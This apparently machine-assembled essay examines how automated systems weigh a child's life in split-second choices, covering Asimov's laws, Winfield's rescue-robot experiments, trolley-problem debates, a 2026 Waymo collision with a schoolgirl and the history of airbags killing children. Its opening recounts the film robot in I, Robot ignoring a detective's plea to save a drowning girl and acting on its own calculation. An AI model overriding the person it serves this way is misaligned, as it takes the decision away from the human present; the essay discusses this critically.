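# Weighing a child's life in automated split-second decisions

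## The problem: two people, one rescue

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should act when their actions help or harm people. One of its harder problems concerns machines that must act within a second or less while a child's life is at risk, such as a self-driving car approaching a child in the road, an airbag in a crash, or a rescue robot that can reach only one of two people. There is no time to ask a person what the machine should do, so its engineers have to decide beforehand, deliberately or by default, whether it should weigh a child's life against someone else's and, if so, how much the child's life should count.

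Alex Proyas's 2004 science fiction film *I, Robot*, set in Chicago in 2035, contains a simple version of the problem. Police detective Del Spooner distrusts humanoid robots because of an accident in which a truck knocked his car and another into a river. According to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *I, Robot (2004)*, a robot jumped in, put Spooner's chance of survival at 45% and that of Sarah, the 12-year-old girl in the other car, at 11%, and saved Spooner. Sarah drowned. Spooner had begged the robot to save her instead, according to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, but it ignored him.

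*There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2010) quotes Spooner's complaint that the girl was "somebody's baby", that an 11% chance of survival was "more than enough", and that "a human being would have known that". The robot faced a forced choice, a situation where someone will be harmed or left unsaved whatever the system does. Another example is a lifeboat with one free seat and two people in the water.

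### Four questions in one scene

Spooner's complaint could mean several things, and people who share it can disagree about where the robot went wrong. The robot's choice depended on the answers to four questions. What did it register about each person? How much weight did it give each life? How did it combine those weights with each person's chance of survival? And are there calculations it should not have acted on, whatever their result?

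In Mukerji's retelling of the scene in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, the robot compared two chances of survival. That comparison is the same whether or not the robot registered that one of the two was a child. The percentages are also ambiguous. Grau takes 45% to be the chance that the robot could save Spooner, while other retellings call it his chance of survival, which might include the chance that he got out alone. A rescuer needs to know how much the rescue would raise someone's chance of survival. Someone with a 45% chance with help and a 40% chance without it gains only five percentage points from being rescued first.

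Recognizing that someone is a child is also different from deciding how much the child's life counts. *PA-SaR* (2026) describes a model in which robots search for simulated disaster victims, each of whom is an adult, an elderly person or a child. At each step, adults are the most likely to move and children the least. This ordering is a modelling choice that draws on research into walking speeds. In this rule, the label "child" helps forecast where a person will be a moment later and doesn't affect how much their survival counts.

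The weight of a life is the number by which a system multiplies the chance that a given person dies or survives. A robot that gives everyone the same weight will go to the person with the better odds, but one that gives a child more weight may go to the child instead if the extra weight makes up for the child's worse odds. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, gives a medical example in which a system must either give priority to a wounded adult with a higher chance of recovery or attend to children first regardless of their state. The survey leaves the answer to the designers' own notion of ethics. A strict rule of attending to children first goes further than giving them more weight, because with any finite weight the system will still choose the adult once the child's chance is low enough.

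So a designer also has to choose how to combine weights and chances. The usual candidate is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If saving a person counts as 1 and failing counts as 0, an attempt that works one time in four has an expected value of 0.25. Comparing the expected values of saving two different people already involves aggregation, which means combining different people's gains and losses into one total or ranking. For example, a doctor aggregates when she splits a scarce drug among five patients instead of giving it all to one who needs the whole dose, on the grounds that five lives outweigh one. A strict order of priority ranks people without adding anything up, and a lottery between them requires neither adding nor ranking.

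Some people would rule out certain calculations altogether, and Grau suspects that Spooner objects to the robot's calculating more than to its result. One possible ground for this objection is a rights-based constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person even when breaking it would produce a better overall outcome. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others. That constraint doesn't obviously apply in the river, since the robot did nothing to Sarah except fail to reach her. Anyone who thinks the robot should not have compared the odds needs some other ground.

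In a small simulated world in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), changing only an agent's decision rule changes whom it tries to rescue. The agent controls a rescue vehicle that can carry at most two victims. Each victim has a deadline, and the user orders the vehicle to fetch one of them, John. The direct route crosses hazardous ground. A utilitarian agent, which looks for the best overall result, drives through the hazards and turns aside on the way to pick up a second victim, Sheila. A "dutiful" agent avoids the hazards, secures its commitment to John, and then takes the opportunity to rescue a third victim, Max.

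### Why the First Law gives no answer

The robots in the film follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov (1942) set out in his short story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

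The robot cannot obey the First Law in the river. If it goes to Spooner, Sarah comes to harm through its inaction, and if it goes to Sarah, Spooner may. If the law is read as a flat prohibition, saving one person ranks no higher than saving neither, because the robot breaks the law in every case. To rank these outcomes, the robot has to count or measure violations, and the law includes no instructions for either.

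Asimov described a way to settle conflicts between the laws. In *Runaround*, each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the stronger potential wins. A robot near danger turns back under the Third Law unless an order sets up a higher potential that sends it on. The story's robot, Speedy, ends up circling a pool of selenium on Mercury because an engineer gave the order casually and its makers had strengthened its Third Law, so the two potentials balance. In the river, however, both demands come from the First Law, and nothing in the wording of the laws makes the potential to save one person stronger than the potential to save another. Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* makes the same point for younger readers: Asimov's rules would compel a robot to rescue a friend, but would not help it choose when two people are about to fall and it can save only one.

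Spooner pleaded with the robot to save Sarah. If the First Law does not settle which of two victims to rescue, the robot should have obeyed him under the Second Law. Its refusal makes more sense if its designers had already turned the First Law into an instruction to minimize expected harm. That instruction may be reasonable, but it is a theory about how to combine chances, which the designers would have had to add themselves.

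The same gap has appeared in real robots. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot an internal simulation that predicted the results of its own actions and those of others nearby. A second robot played the part of a human heading for a hole. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot's rule was to take an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it was to take the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human. It could collide with the "human" to prevent the fall. In a blog post on the same work, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports that the robot succeeded every time.

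The team then added a second "human". In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield writes that the robot clearly had time to save one, but it sometimes started toward the first, detected the second, changed course and reached neither. He calls this dithering. The team had considered programming a rule for whom to save but decided against it, partly because Winfield believes ethicists should choose such a rule and partly because the team wanted a balanced dilemma.

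That decision should be made at design time, the months when engineers set the machine's rules, rather than at run time, the moment when the machine applies them. For example, a programmer might set a braking threshold in March that a car uses in November. If engineers leave a question open at design time, it can still come up at run time. Even an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with whichever "human" the robot detects first, would probably have prevented many of the 14 double failures.

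Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the robot's rule in a form that software could check exhaustively. To do this, they had to add three things to "do no harm": a severity score for each outcome (for instance, 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole), an order of priority that puts humans ahead of robots, and a method for handling several humans, which adds up their scores and keeps the actions with the lowest total. With those scores, blocking one person while the other falls totals 4 + 10 = 14, against 20 if both fall, so saving one person ranks above saving neither.

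The total is 14 both ways, so neither one ranks higher. The program then picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its own destination. In the test, on a grid of 25 squares, the first "human" never fell and the second sometimes did. Dennis and colleagues traced the difference to an accident of the set-up. The robot's first move was always toward the same far corner, and whenever both "humans" were in danger at once, the hole lay between the robot and the second. Nobody had decided that the first should live, though the priority list could have included such a decision, since it can treat a single individual as a type of its own. An engineer could presumably put "child" above "adult" in the same way.

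### A child in the road

Suppose that a child runs out in front of a self-driving car that is too close to stop. It can brake and hit the child, or swerve and hit someone on the pavement. As in the river, there are two people, two sets of odds and very little time. But the robot in the film responded to a danger that a truck had created, whereas here the car itself is the danger.

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguishes between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them. Doctors who withhold a scarce drug from one patient to save five are weighing "aid against aid". The driver of a runaway tram, who must steer toward either five workers or one, faces "a conflict of negative duties" and should do the least injury he can. People dispute the mixed case, in which someone injures one person to help others.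 Foot thinks the negative duty is generally stricter, and gives the example that a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children.

In those terms the robot in the river weighed aid against aid, and the car resembles the tram. A University of Colorado course handout considers instructing a driverless car never to harm a human being, and finds that the instruction fails because the car is arguably about to harm someone no matter what. The robot in the river could not fully obey the First Law's clause about inaction, and the car cannot obey the clause about injury either.

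Sorting cases in this way is harder than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses one rough test: an agent allows a harm, rather than doing it, if the harm would have happened even if the agent had never existed. Sarah would still have drowned without the robot, but the child would have crossed the road safely without the car. The test has known failures, however. Suppose a king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten, so by this test the king kills him, when he plainly only lets him die.

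Philosophers also disagree about how much the distinction matters. Warren Quinn held that the right against being harmed is stronger than the right to be helped, so overriding it takes a much weightier reason. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, so for them one rule could serve both a rescue robot and a car. On Quinn's view, a rule acceptable for choosing whom to pull from the water might be unacceptable for choosing whom to hit.

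The disagreement matters even when the same number of people would die either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Frances Kamm in which a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto five others. Kamm argues that the bystander must leave the trolley alone, because turning it kills people and leaving it only lets people die. A robot facing two equally placed swimmers has no such default and has to pick one. A car has a default only if holding its course toward the child counts as letting the child die. If the car is like Foot's tram driver, holding its course does not count as letting die, because the car kills someone either way.

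People disagree again when the driver can save the child only by dying herself. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, some people would say that she kills the child unjustly if she drives on, while others would permit it because she isn't responsible for the child being in the road and need not sacrifice herself. Both judgments are about a human driver. According to the Colorado handout, a human driver would probably panic and make a snap decision, whereas the people who program a driverless car can consider the same choice years in advance.

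## What time pressure changes for people and for machines

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, hit a child in the road in Santa Monica, California. Nobody was inside the car, and the child had minor injuries. Two US agencies opened investigations: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety.

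### The Santa Monica collision

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

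The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed or probable cause. Waymo said in a statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymo also said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* says the board concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but the board's preliminary account draws no such conclusion.

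NHTSA is investigating more than how well the car braked. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The agency also asked how Waymo's cars detect and classify children, which the next section covers, and how they decide what to do. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), published on November 9, mentions the January inquiry but reports no outcome. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the collision among its ongoing cases.

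### How far a car travels before it stops

A car covers some distance before its brakes start to work and some more while they slow it down:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 17 mph, a car moves 7.6 meters every second. Suppose it brakes hard on a dry road and slows by 8 meters per second every second. Braking then takes 7.6² / 16, or 3.6 meters. If a machine starts braking 0.25 seconds after the child appears, the car travels another 1.9 meters first and stops in 5.5 meters. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 11.4 meters first and stops in 15. In this example, the car travels much farther while the driver reacts than while it brakes.

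These figures are assumptions, not measurements from Santa Monica, but they allow a rough reconstruction. A car that brakes this way after 0.25 seconds and makes contact at 6 mph must have been about 5.1 meters from the child when she appeared. It would have reached her a little under 0.9 seconds later. The table shows what would have happened at other speeds.

| Speed when the child appears | Stopping distance, 0.25 s delay | Stopping distance, 1.5 s delay | Impact speed at 5.1 m, 0.25 s delay |
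|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 4.5 m | 12.9 m | No impact |
| 17 mph | 5.5 m | 15.0 m | 6 mph |
| 25 mph | 10.6 m | 24.6 m | 21 mph |

With the same brakes and quick reaction, a car traveling at 15 mph would have stopped about half a meter short of the girl. One traveling at the legal limit of 25 mph would have hit her at 21 mph.

Steering would have helped much less. If the tires grip as well sideways as they do in braking, a car using all its grip to swerve could have moved about 0.7 meters to one side before reaching her. She was near the right-hand edge of the car's front, so a swerve to the left, toward the queue, might just have missed her. If it hadn't, the car would have hit her at close to 17 mph rather than 6. Most of what could happen to her depended on how fast the car was already going when she appeared.

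The calculation also helps in judging Waymo's comparison with a human driver. On the same assumptions, a driver who hit the girl at 14 mph would have started braking after about half a second, which is quick for a person. One who took 1.5 seconds would have hit her at the full 17 mph. So the company doesn't seem to have chosen a driver with unusually slow reactions. But its comparison is with a driver "in this same situation", which presumably means one also traveling at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning might have been going more slowly.

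### Choosing between victims in one second

Haste also makes people's choices less reliable, as Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues found in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). They put 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane. The driver had no brake and used the arrow keys to choose which to hit, with either four seconds or one second to decide. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Excluding four participants left 909 trials at each pace.

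They then used logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a choice between two options, to give each obstacle a "value of life" score. The difference between two scores determines the chance that a driver will spare one obstacle rather than the other:

chance of sparing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In the four-second trials, a boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. Leaving aside any preference for one lane, this difference of 0.64 means a 65.5% chance of sparing the boy over the man, compared with 50% if their scores were equal.

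That 65.5% is a prediction from the whole set of trials, most of which involved neither a boy nor a man. There were 153 possible pairings, so each came up only about six times at each pace. Predictions for a single pairing can therefore be badly wrong. The scores predicted that drivers would hit a man rather than a woman 41.8% of the time, but in the four-second trials they hit the man in four of the five direct comparisons.

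A model with a separate score for each obstacle predicted choices only slightly better than one with a single score for each category, such as "human" or "animal", although the researchers had expected a clearer advantage. When participants had four seconds to choose, the detailed model predicted 91.64% of choices correctly and the category model 91.20%, a difference of about four trials in 909. The category model scored better on the researchers' statistical test, which penalizes extra complexity, because it had only 7 adjustable numbers and the detailed model had 20.

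These results don't show that people valued children and adults equally, because only a choice between two people could reveal a preference for children, and there were few of those. Many of the pairings set a person against an animal or an object, where the category alone is usually enough to predict the choice. Even a model that included a 65.5% preference for children would get about a third of the choices between a child and an adult wrong. The category model could also use the car's starting lane to break ties, because drivers with four seconds were somewhat reluctant to change lanes. Sütfeld and colleagues still expected age to matter in a larger experiment.

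The effect of time pressure was clearer. When one lane was empty, drivers hit the only obstacle 2.8% of the time if they had four seconds and 12.0% of the time if they had one. Nobody has a moral reason to hit something when the other lane is free, so the researchers treated these cases as slips.

The range of scores also shrank by half in the one-second trials. That might mean people's preferences weaken when they hurry, but slips could produce much of the same effect. Someone who slips 12% of the time will follow even a firm preference only 88% of the time. In the model, 88% corresponds to a gap of about 2.0 between two scores, and 97.2% to a gap of about 3.5. Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two explanations.

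They nevertheless argue that algorithms can be "largely preferable" to people when time is very short. Their experiment supports part of that claim, since a computer is unlikely to press the wrong key under pressure as a flustered person might. But no algorithm drove in the experiment, and avoiding such mistakes does not help decide whom the car should spare.

### More time to think

Suter and Hertwig had already studied time pressure in slower dilemmas in *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011). They asked people about cases such as the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a stranger into its path. As Sütfeld and colleagues summarize the study, one group had to answer within 8 seconds and the other had to think for 3 minutes first. In cases with a strong conflict, the hurried group gave fewer utilitarian answers, meaning they were less willing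 to sacrifice one person to save several. In a second experiment without time limits, people told to answer intuitively also gave fewer utilitarian answers than those told to deliberate.

This fits a popular theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He holds that people have a fast emotional response against certain harmful acts, and that slower reasoning has to override it before they accept the harm for a better overall outcome.

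The virtual drivers fit the theory less well. They were reluctant to change lanes only when they had four seconds, so more time made them less inclined to intervene. But the two experiments may be measuring different things. Eight seconds is a long time in a car, and most of the driving trials offered no way to save more people by sacrificing fewer. Choosing between one boy and one man has no obvious utilitarian answer unless the driver counts the years each has left.

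Later experiments have used groups of pedestrians, which makes the comparison easier. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers in the field. In one pair of driving experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, time pressure reduced utilitarian choices, as Suter and Hertwig would predict. In another experiment, 32 people had two seconds to respond in poor visibility, and more than a third failed to avoid a group of five pedestrians even when there was nobody on the other side. Eye tracking showed that they glanced left and right less often in the critical moments. Some may never have seen the alternative, in which case their "choice" reveals little about their values.

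In two experiments, with 87 and 88 participants, researchers prompted some drivers to feel protective, as a parent would. Those drivers were less likely to hit a child, especially when they had little time. In another experiment, with 60 participants, time pressure made people more willing to sacrifice themselves. So time pressure doesn't simply remove concern for a child, and it may strengthen some protective responses. An engineer who wanted to copy human behavior would have to choose between the decisions people make in a hurry and those they make calmly. Surveys, which a later section covers, mostly record the calm decisions.

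### When haste is an excuse

People rarely blame a driver who swerves the wrong way in an emergency. Sütfeld and colleagues, citing the philosophers Gogoll and Müller, explain that such a driver has incomplete knowledge of the situation and only a fraction of a second to respond. The designers of a self-driving car cannot use lack of time as an excuse, because they choose its rule when they design it.

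The designers' rule also runs in every car. An event that happens to a single car once in a million years will happen about once a year in a fleet of a million. The designers can therefore expect it to happen to somebody, even though any one passenger has little reason to think about it.

Panic can excuse an action without justifying it. A panicking driver who hits a child to avoid a trash can has done the wrong thing, but may not deserve blame for it. Engineers who deliberately programmed a car to respond the same way could not plead panic. They would lack that excuse whether their rule favored children or ignored age, so the argument doesn't show which rule they should write.

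Lack of time doesn't always excuse drivers either. Someone who speeds past a school and then has no time to react is partly responsible for the lack of time. In a sense, drivers also make some decisions in advance, as engineers do, because they choose a speed before any child appears. But engineers have more time and better information, and thousands of cars will repeat their decision.

Designers might reply that they cannot foresee every case. This reply has some merit, especially for systems that learn. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare machine learning to training a dog. Trainers reward the dog for sitting until it sits on command, without wiring its brain by hand. Similarly, programmers supply examples of good and bad outputs, and the system develops a procedure that they hope will also work in new situations. They may not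 know in advance what it will do in a particular collision.

But this defense rests on ignorance rather than lack of time, and it excuses less. Nobody at Waymo could have known that this girl would get out of that car at that moment, but anyone could have known that children sometimes run out between stopped cars near a school. Engineers can choose a cautious speed for such situations and test the result without predicting any single case. They also know beforehand that a learned system may surprise them, which is a reason to leave a wider safety margin.

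Once a fault has appeared, a company can less easily claim that it didn't know about it. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of over 3,000 vehicles because its software could let them pass school buses with flashing red lights. According to Reuters, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo had said the software fix was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. A human driver who misjudges a school bus makes one mistake in one place, while a fleet can repeat the same mistake until somebody corrects the software. That correction can also reach every car, which training could not do for human drivers.

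### Whether forced choices are too rare to matter

Cars almost never face a forced choice between two people, so this may seem like a lot of attention to give the problem. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025 and 186 more by early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still, when a car rarely has many options. These figures do not show how many of the cars had to choose between two people.

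The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a more general reason to doubt that such choices will arise. As Keeling (2019) explains in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision can usually avoid the dilemma, while one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt. The Santa Monica figures fit this argument quite well, since the car could have stopped at 15 mph and could barely have swerved at 17 mph.

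Defenders of the topic have tried to find exceptions. In one that Keeling takes from the transportation researcher Noah Goodall, a bus swerves into a self-driving car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. The bus creates the danger, so the car could face this choice even if it was driving well. That seems possible, though it's hard to know how often it would happen.

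Keeling's main reply is that imaginary dilemmas could be useful however rarely they occur in reality. He points out that physicists use the ideal gas law, although no ideal gas exists, because it describes how the properties of real gases are related. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement, and a self-driving car could knock the motorcyclist out of the way, killing one person and saving many. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to do it. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake instead, which suggests that killing someone differs morally from allowing people to die. If that is true in the imaginary case, he sees no reason why it wouldn't be true on an ordinary road.

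Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that real collisions involve uncertainty, whereas in a trolley problem the reader knows exactly who will die. They think reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers that a car has to combine two separate inputs: how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Trolley problems bear only on the second, but the car needs both. Basl and Behrends add that a philosopher can write a trolley problem in which the switch works only 80% of the time.

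Their own objection is harder to answer. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car on rare accidents so that it will hit one person rather than five. The other replies that too much of this training could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even make it get into accidents more often. If that is right, the programmers should leave the rare cases out, even though the car might then hit five people instead of one. They would still be following the principle of saving the most lives, because they would be applying it to everything the car does.

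This seems compatible with Keeling's argument. An imaginary dilemma may help the programmers decide what they care about, but not what to put in the training data. Whether the rare cases make a car worse at everything else is an empirical question, and Basl and Behrends offer the dispute as an illustration, not as evidence of this effect.

Ordinary driving contains smaller versions of the same choice. Goodall argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that the ethics of self-driving cars should include everyday decisions about risk as well as dramatic crashes. A car has to decide how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian might step out, or when to accept a small risk in overtaking a cyclist. If it moves half a meter away from a row of parked cars, it gives more room to a child who might run out and less to a cyclist coming the other way. Probably no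 one will be hurt on any given trip, but over millions of trips the choice of position helps determine who gets hurt.

Choosing a speed involves a similar trade, usually between one person's safety and other people's time. Driving 100 meters at 15 mph instead of 17 takes about 1.8 seconds longer. The car in Santa Monica had no passenger to delay, although someone may have been waiting for it. Engineers who choose the higher speed accept some extra danger to children to save a little time, even if they never put a number on either.

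## How a machine registers that someone is a child

A cautious speed only helps if the car detects the child. Self-driving software usually processes sensor data in four steps before choosing a path. It detects that something is there, gives it a label with a confidence score, predicts where it will go, and estimates how badly a collision would injure it. The planner then uses those results to compare possible paths and choose one. Some newer systems use a single network trained to turn camera images directly into a path, which makes the steps harder to inspect.

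Errors about children can start at detection, the first step, which all later steps depend on. At the same distance, a child covers fewer pixels in a camera image than an adult and reflects fewer pulses back to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A parked car that hides an adult up to the chest can hide a six-year-old completely.

When the software classifies a figure, it might give it a score of 0.95 for "pedestrian", 0.6 for "child" and 0.3 for "adult". These scores reflect how closely the image matches examples from training, and 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that six in ten such figures are children. Engineers decide in advance how high a score must be before the system acts on it. The software may label a short adult as a child, or a tall 12-year-old as an adult. Some systems have no label for children at all, so they classify both a toddler and a police officer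 as "pedestrian".

If a system labels someone as a child, the label can change the path it predicts for them. The simulated search robots in *PA-SaR* treated children as the people least likely to move, which may suit a disaster site. The same assumption would be dangerous for a child on a curb, who might run after a ball. At the fourth step, height affects which part of the body the car strikes, and age affects how well the person survives the impact.

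A system can protect children without identifying them, for instance by slowing down wherever parked cars could hide someone. But children's bodies differ from adults', and a system that ignores the differences can kill a child, as the first frontal airbags did.

### An airbag for an average man

Airbags have to act faster than any self-driving car. Kahane (2006) explains in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* that in a 30 mph crash into a barrier, people stay in their seats for about the first 50 milliseconds, and the bag has to fill before they start to move. Sensors measure how sharply the car is slowing, and a control module fires the bag if the crash seems severe enough. In the early systems, no part of this process registered who was in the seat.

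The air bag inflated as though the passenger were a grown man, because the federal standard required carmakers to show that it would protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph barrier crash. This was a sensible priority in the early 1980s, when fewer than 15% of people wore belts. But a bag that can stop an unbelted man has to inflate with great force, and it hits anyone within two or three inches of its cover at full force.

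An infant in a rear-facing seat in the front is always close to the passenger airbag. Older children usually got that close by sliding forward when the driver braked, especially if they wore no belt. Kindelberger, Chidester and Ferguson, in *Air Bag Crash Investigations*, counted 114 confirmed cases in which a passenger airbag had killed a child who was not in a rear-facing seat. In 95 of them, the driver had braked to avoid a crash, which moved the child toward the bag before the impact.

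By November 1996, according to NHTSA's *The Safety Problem*, airbags had saved an estimated 1,664 lives, 164 of them passengers. The agency had also identified 31 crashes in which the passenger airbag killed a child. Nine of the children were infants in rear-facing seats, 18 had no restraint, two wore only the lap belt, and two wore both lap and shoulder belts. Airbags had also killed one adult passenger and 19 drivers. They had therefore saved about 79 drivers for each driver killed, but only about five passengers for each passenger killed.

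Even that comparison understates the harm to children, because the passengers saved were mostly adults and those killed were mostly children. Kahane studied seats with first-generation airbags from 1990 to 2003. Among passengers aged 13 and over, the airbag caused 9 deaths in crashes that people should have survived, compared with 3,899 deaths in frontal crashes of all kinds. Among children aged 12 and under, the figures were 146 and 351. Early analyses found that airbags raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age 10 but lowered it for adults in the same seat.

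Laboratory work in the 1970s had shown engineers that airbags could injure people close to them, and carmakers had tested inflators with more than one power level partly to protect children. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) cites a 1984 government analysis that listed a switch in the seat that could measure an occupant's size or weight. The agency's analysts had considered the risk to children at design time but underestimated it, concluding in 1980 that airbags would, on balance, give small children substantial protection.

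Deaths from frontal airbags continued for years because older cars stayed on the road. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2007) gives 180 children among 284 confirmed deaths by July 2007. The 2009 report of the same title gives 191 children among 296 by January 2009, after investigators had confirmed more cases. Only one of the confirmed deaths, a child's, occurred in 2008. By then airbags had saved an estimated 28,244 people.

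### Warnings and weaker bags

The simplest remedy was to persuade parents to put children in the back seat, which didn't reduce adults' own protection. NHTSA warned about infants in 1991, extended the warning to older children in 1995, and required stronger labels from early 1997. NHTSA's 2010 retrospective, *Special Crash Investigations*, reports that 78% of parents surveyed in 1996 thought the front seat was safe for children aged 8 and under in a car with a passenger airbag. By 2002, only 18% did. In crash data from three states, the share of child passengers up to age 3 who rode in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, while the share among those aged 8 to 12 fell only from 39% to 35%.

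Warnings didn't change the airbags, so in March 1997 NHTSA also made it easier for carmakers to weaken them by allowing a gentler test in place of the barrier crash. This put children's safety in conflict with that of some adults, since a weaker airbag might not stop a large person who wasn't wearing a seat belt.

The agency had projected that if every vehicle had the existing airbags and nothing else changed, the airbags would kill 128 children a year and save 714 passengers aged 13 and over. The 1997 rule describes the 128 as deaths over the life of one model year's vehicles. The annual and model-year counts are equal if sales are steady, because each year's deaths then come from vehicles of every age. The agency raised its estimate of child deaths to 140 using newer data.

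NHTSA estimated that weakening the bags by up to 35% would save 47 of those children. But the weaker bags would save 34 to 280 fewer teenage and adult passengers and 16 to 151 fewer drivers, a total of 50 to 431 people, or between one and nine for each child saved. They would help some adults too, including up to 22 belted passengers and most of the 32 adults whom the existing bags might kill because they sat or leaned too close. These gains could cancel the losses at the low end of the range but would make little difference at the high end.

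The range was so wide partly because nobody knew what share of fatal crashes resembled the laboratory test. Carmakers put it at about 10% and accused the agency of exaggerating the harm. The agency calculated 34% but used values from 34% to 100% in its estimates. Some safety groups opposed the change because they expected many more adults to die.

Under the high estimate, simply adding up lives would have weighed heavily against the rule. NHTSA wrote that its decision was "driven less by calculations" than by the need to deal quickly with the deaths airbags were causing. It also feared that the public would reject airbags altogether, which would lead to more deaths later. Neither reason requires a child's life to count for more than an adult's. The first resembles Foot's view that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, and the second is a prediction about future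 deaths.

Children benefited more than the agency had expected. Kahane compared earlier cars with those certified under the gentler test, most of which had weaker or otherwise redesigned airbags. For front-seat passengers aged 12 and under, the risk of death in a frontal crash was 45% lower in the newer cars, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 56%. The risk fell most at the ages where the old airbags had done the most harm.

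| Age of child | Deaths caused by first-generation airbags, per 100 frontal-crash deaths | Reduction in frontal-crash fatality risk with redesigned bags |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 64 | 59% |
| 1–5 | 51 | 58% |
| 6–10 | 32 | 31% |
| 11–12 | 6 | 8% |

Kahane's figures can also be used to roughly separate the effects of the warnings and the redesign. Before 1998, first-generation airbags killed about 887 children per billion vehicle-years in otherwise survivable crashes. From 1998 to 2003, the rate for the same kind of airbag was 353, a fall of 60% that presumably came mostly from changes in where and how children sat. The rate for redesigned bags in those years was 62, which is 83% lower than for first-generation bags. Some of that second difference may reflect who owned the older cars. Kindelberger and colleagues raise the concern that people buying used cars with airbags for the first time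 might have paid less attention to the earlier campaigns.

Kahane found no significant change for adults and concluded that the redesign had preserved the benefits of the original bags. The best estimate for drivers was no difference in deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% reduction to a 4% increase. But that interval includes the increase of 0.3% to 2.8% that NHTSA had predicted among correctly seated adults before the change. Between 1990 and 2003, 29,361 drivers with first-generation airbags died in frontal crashes, and 1% of that is about 294, more than all the deaths that investigators had attributed to airbags by 2007. The study therefore rules out a large increase in driver deaths, but not an increase greater than the number of children saved.

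Carmakers had also weakened the bags less than NHTSA expected, cutting peak pressure by an average of about 13% instead of 20% to 35%. This may help explain why adults lost so little, though it makes the size of the improvement for children more surprising.

### Switches and seat sensors

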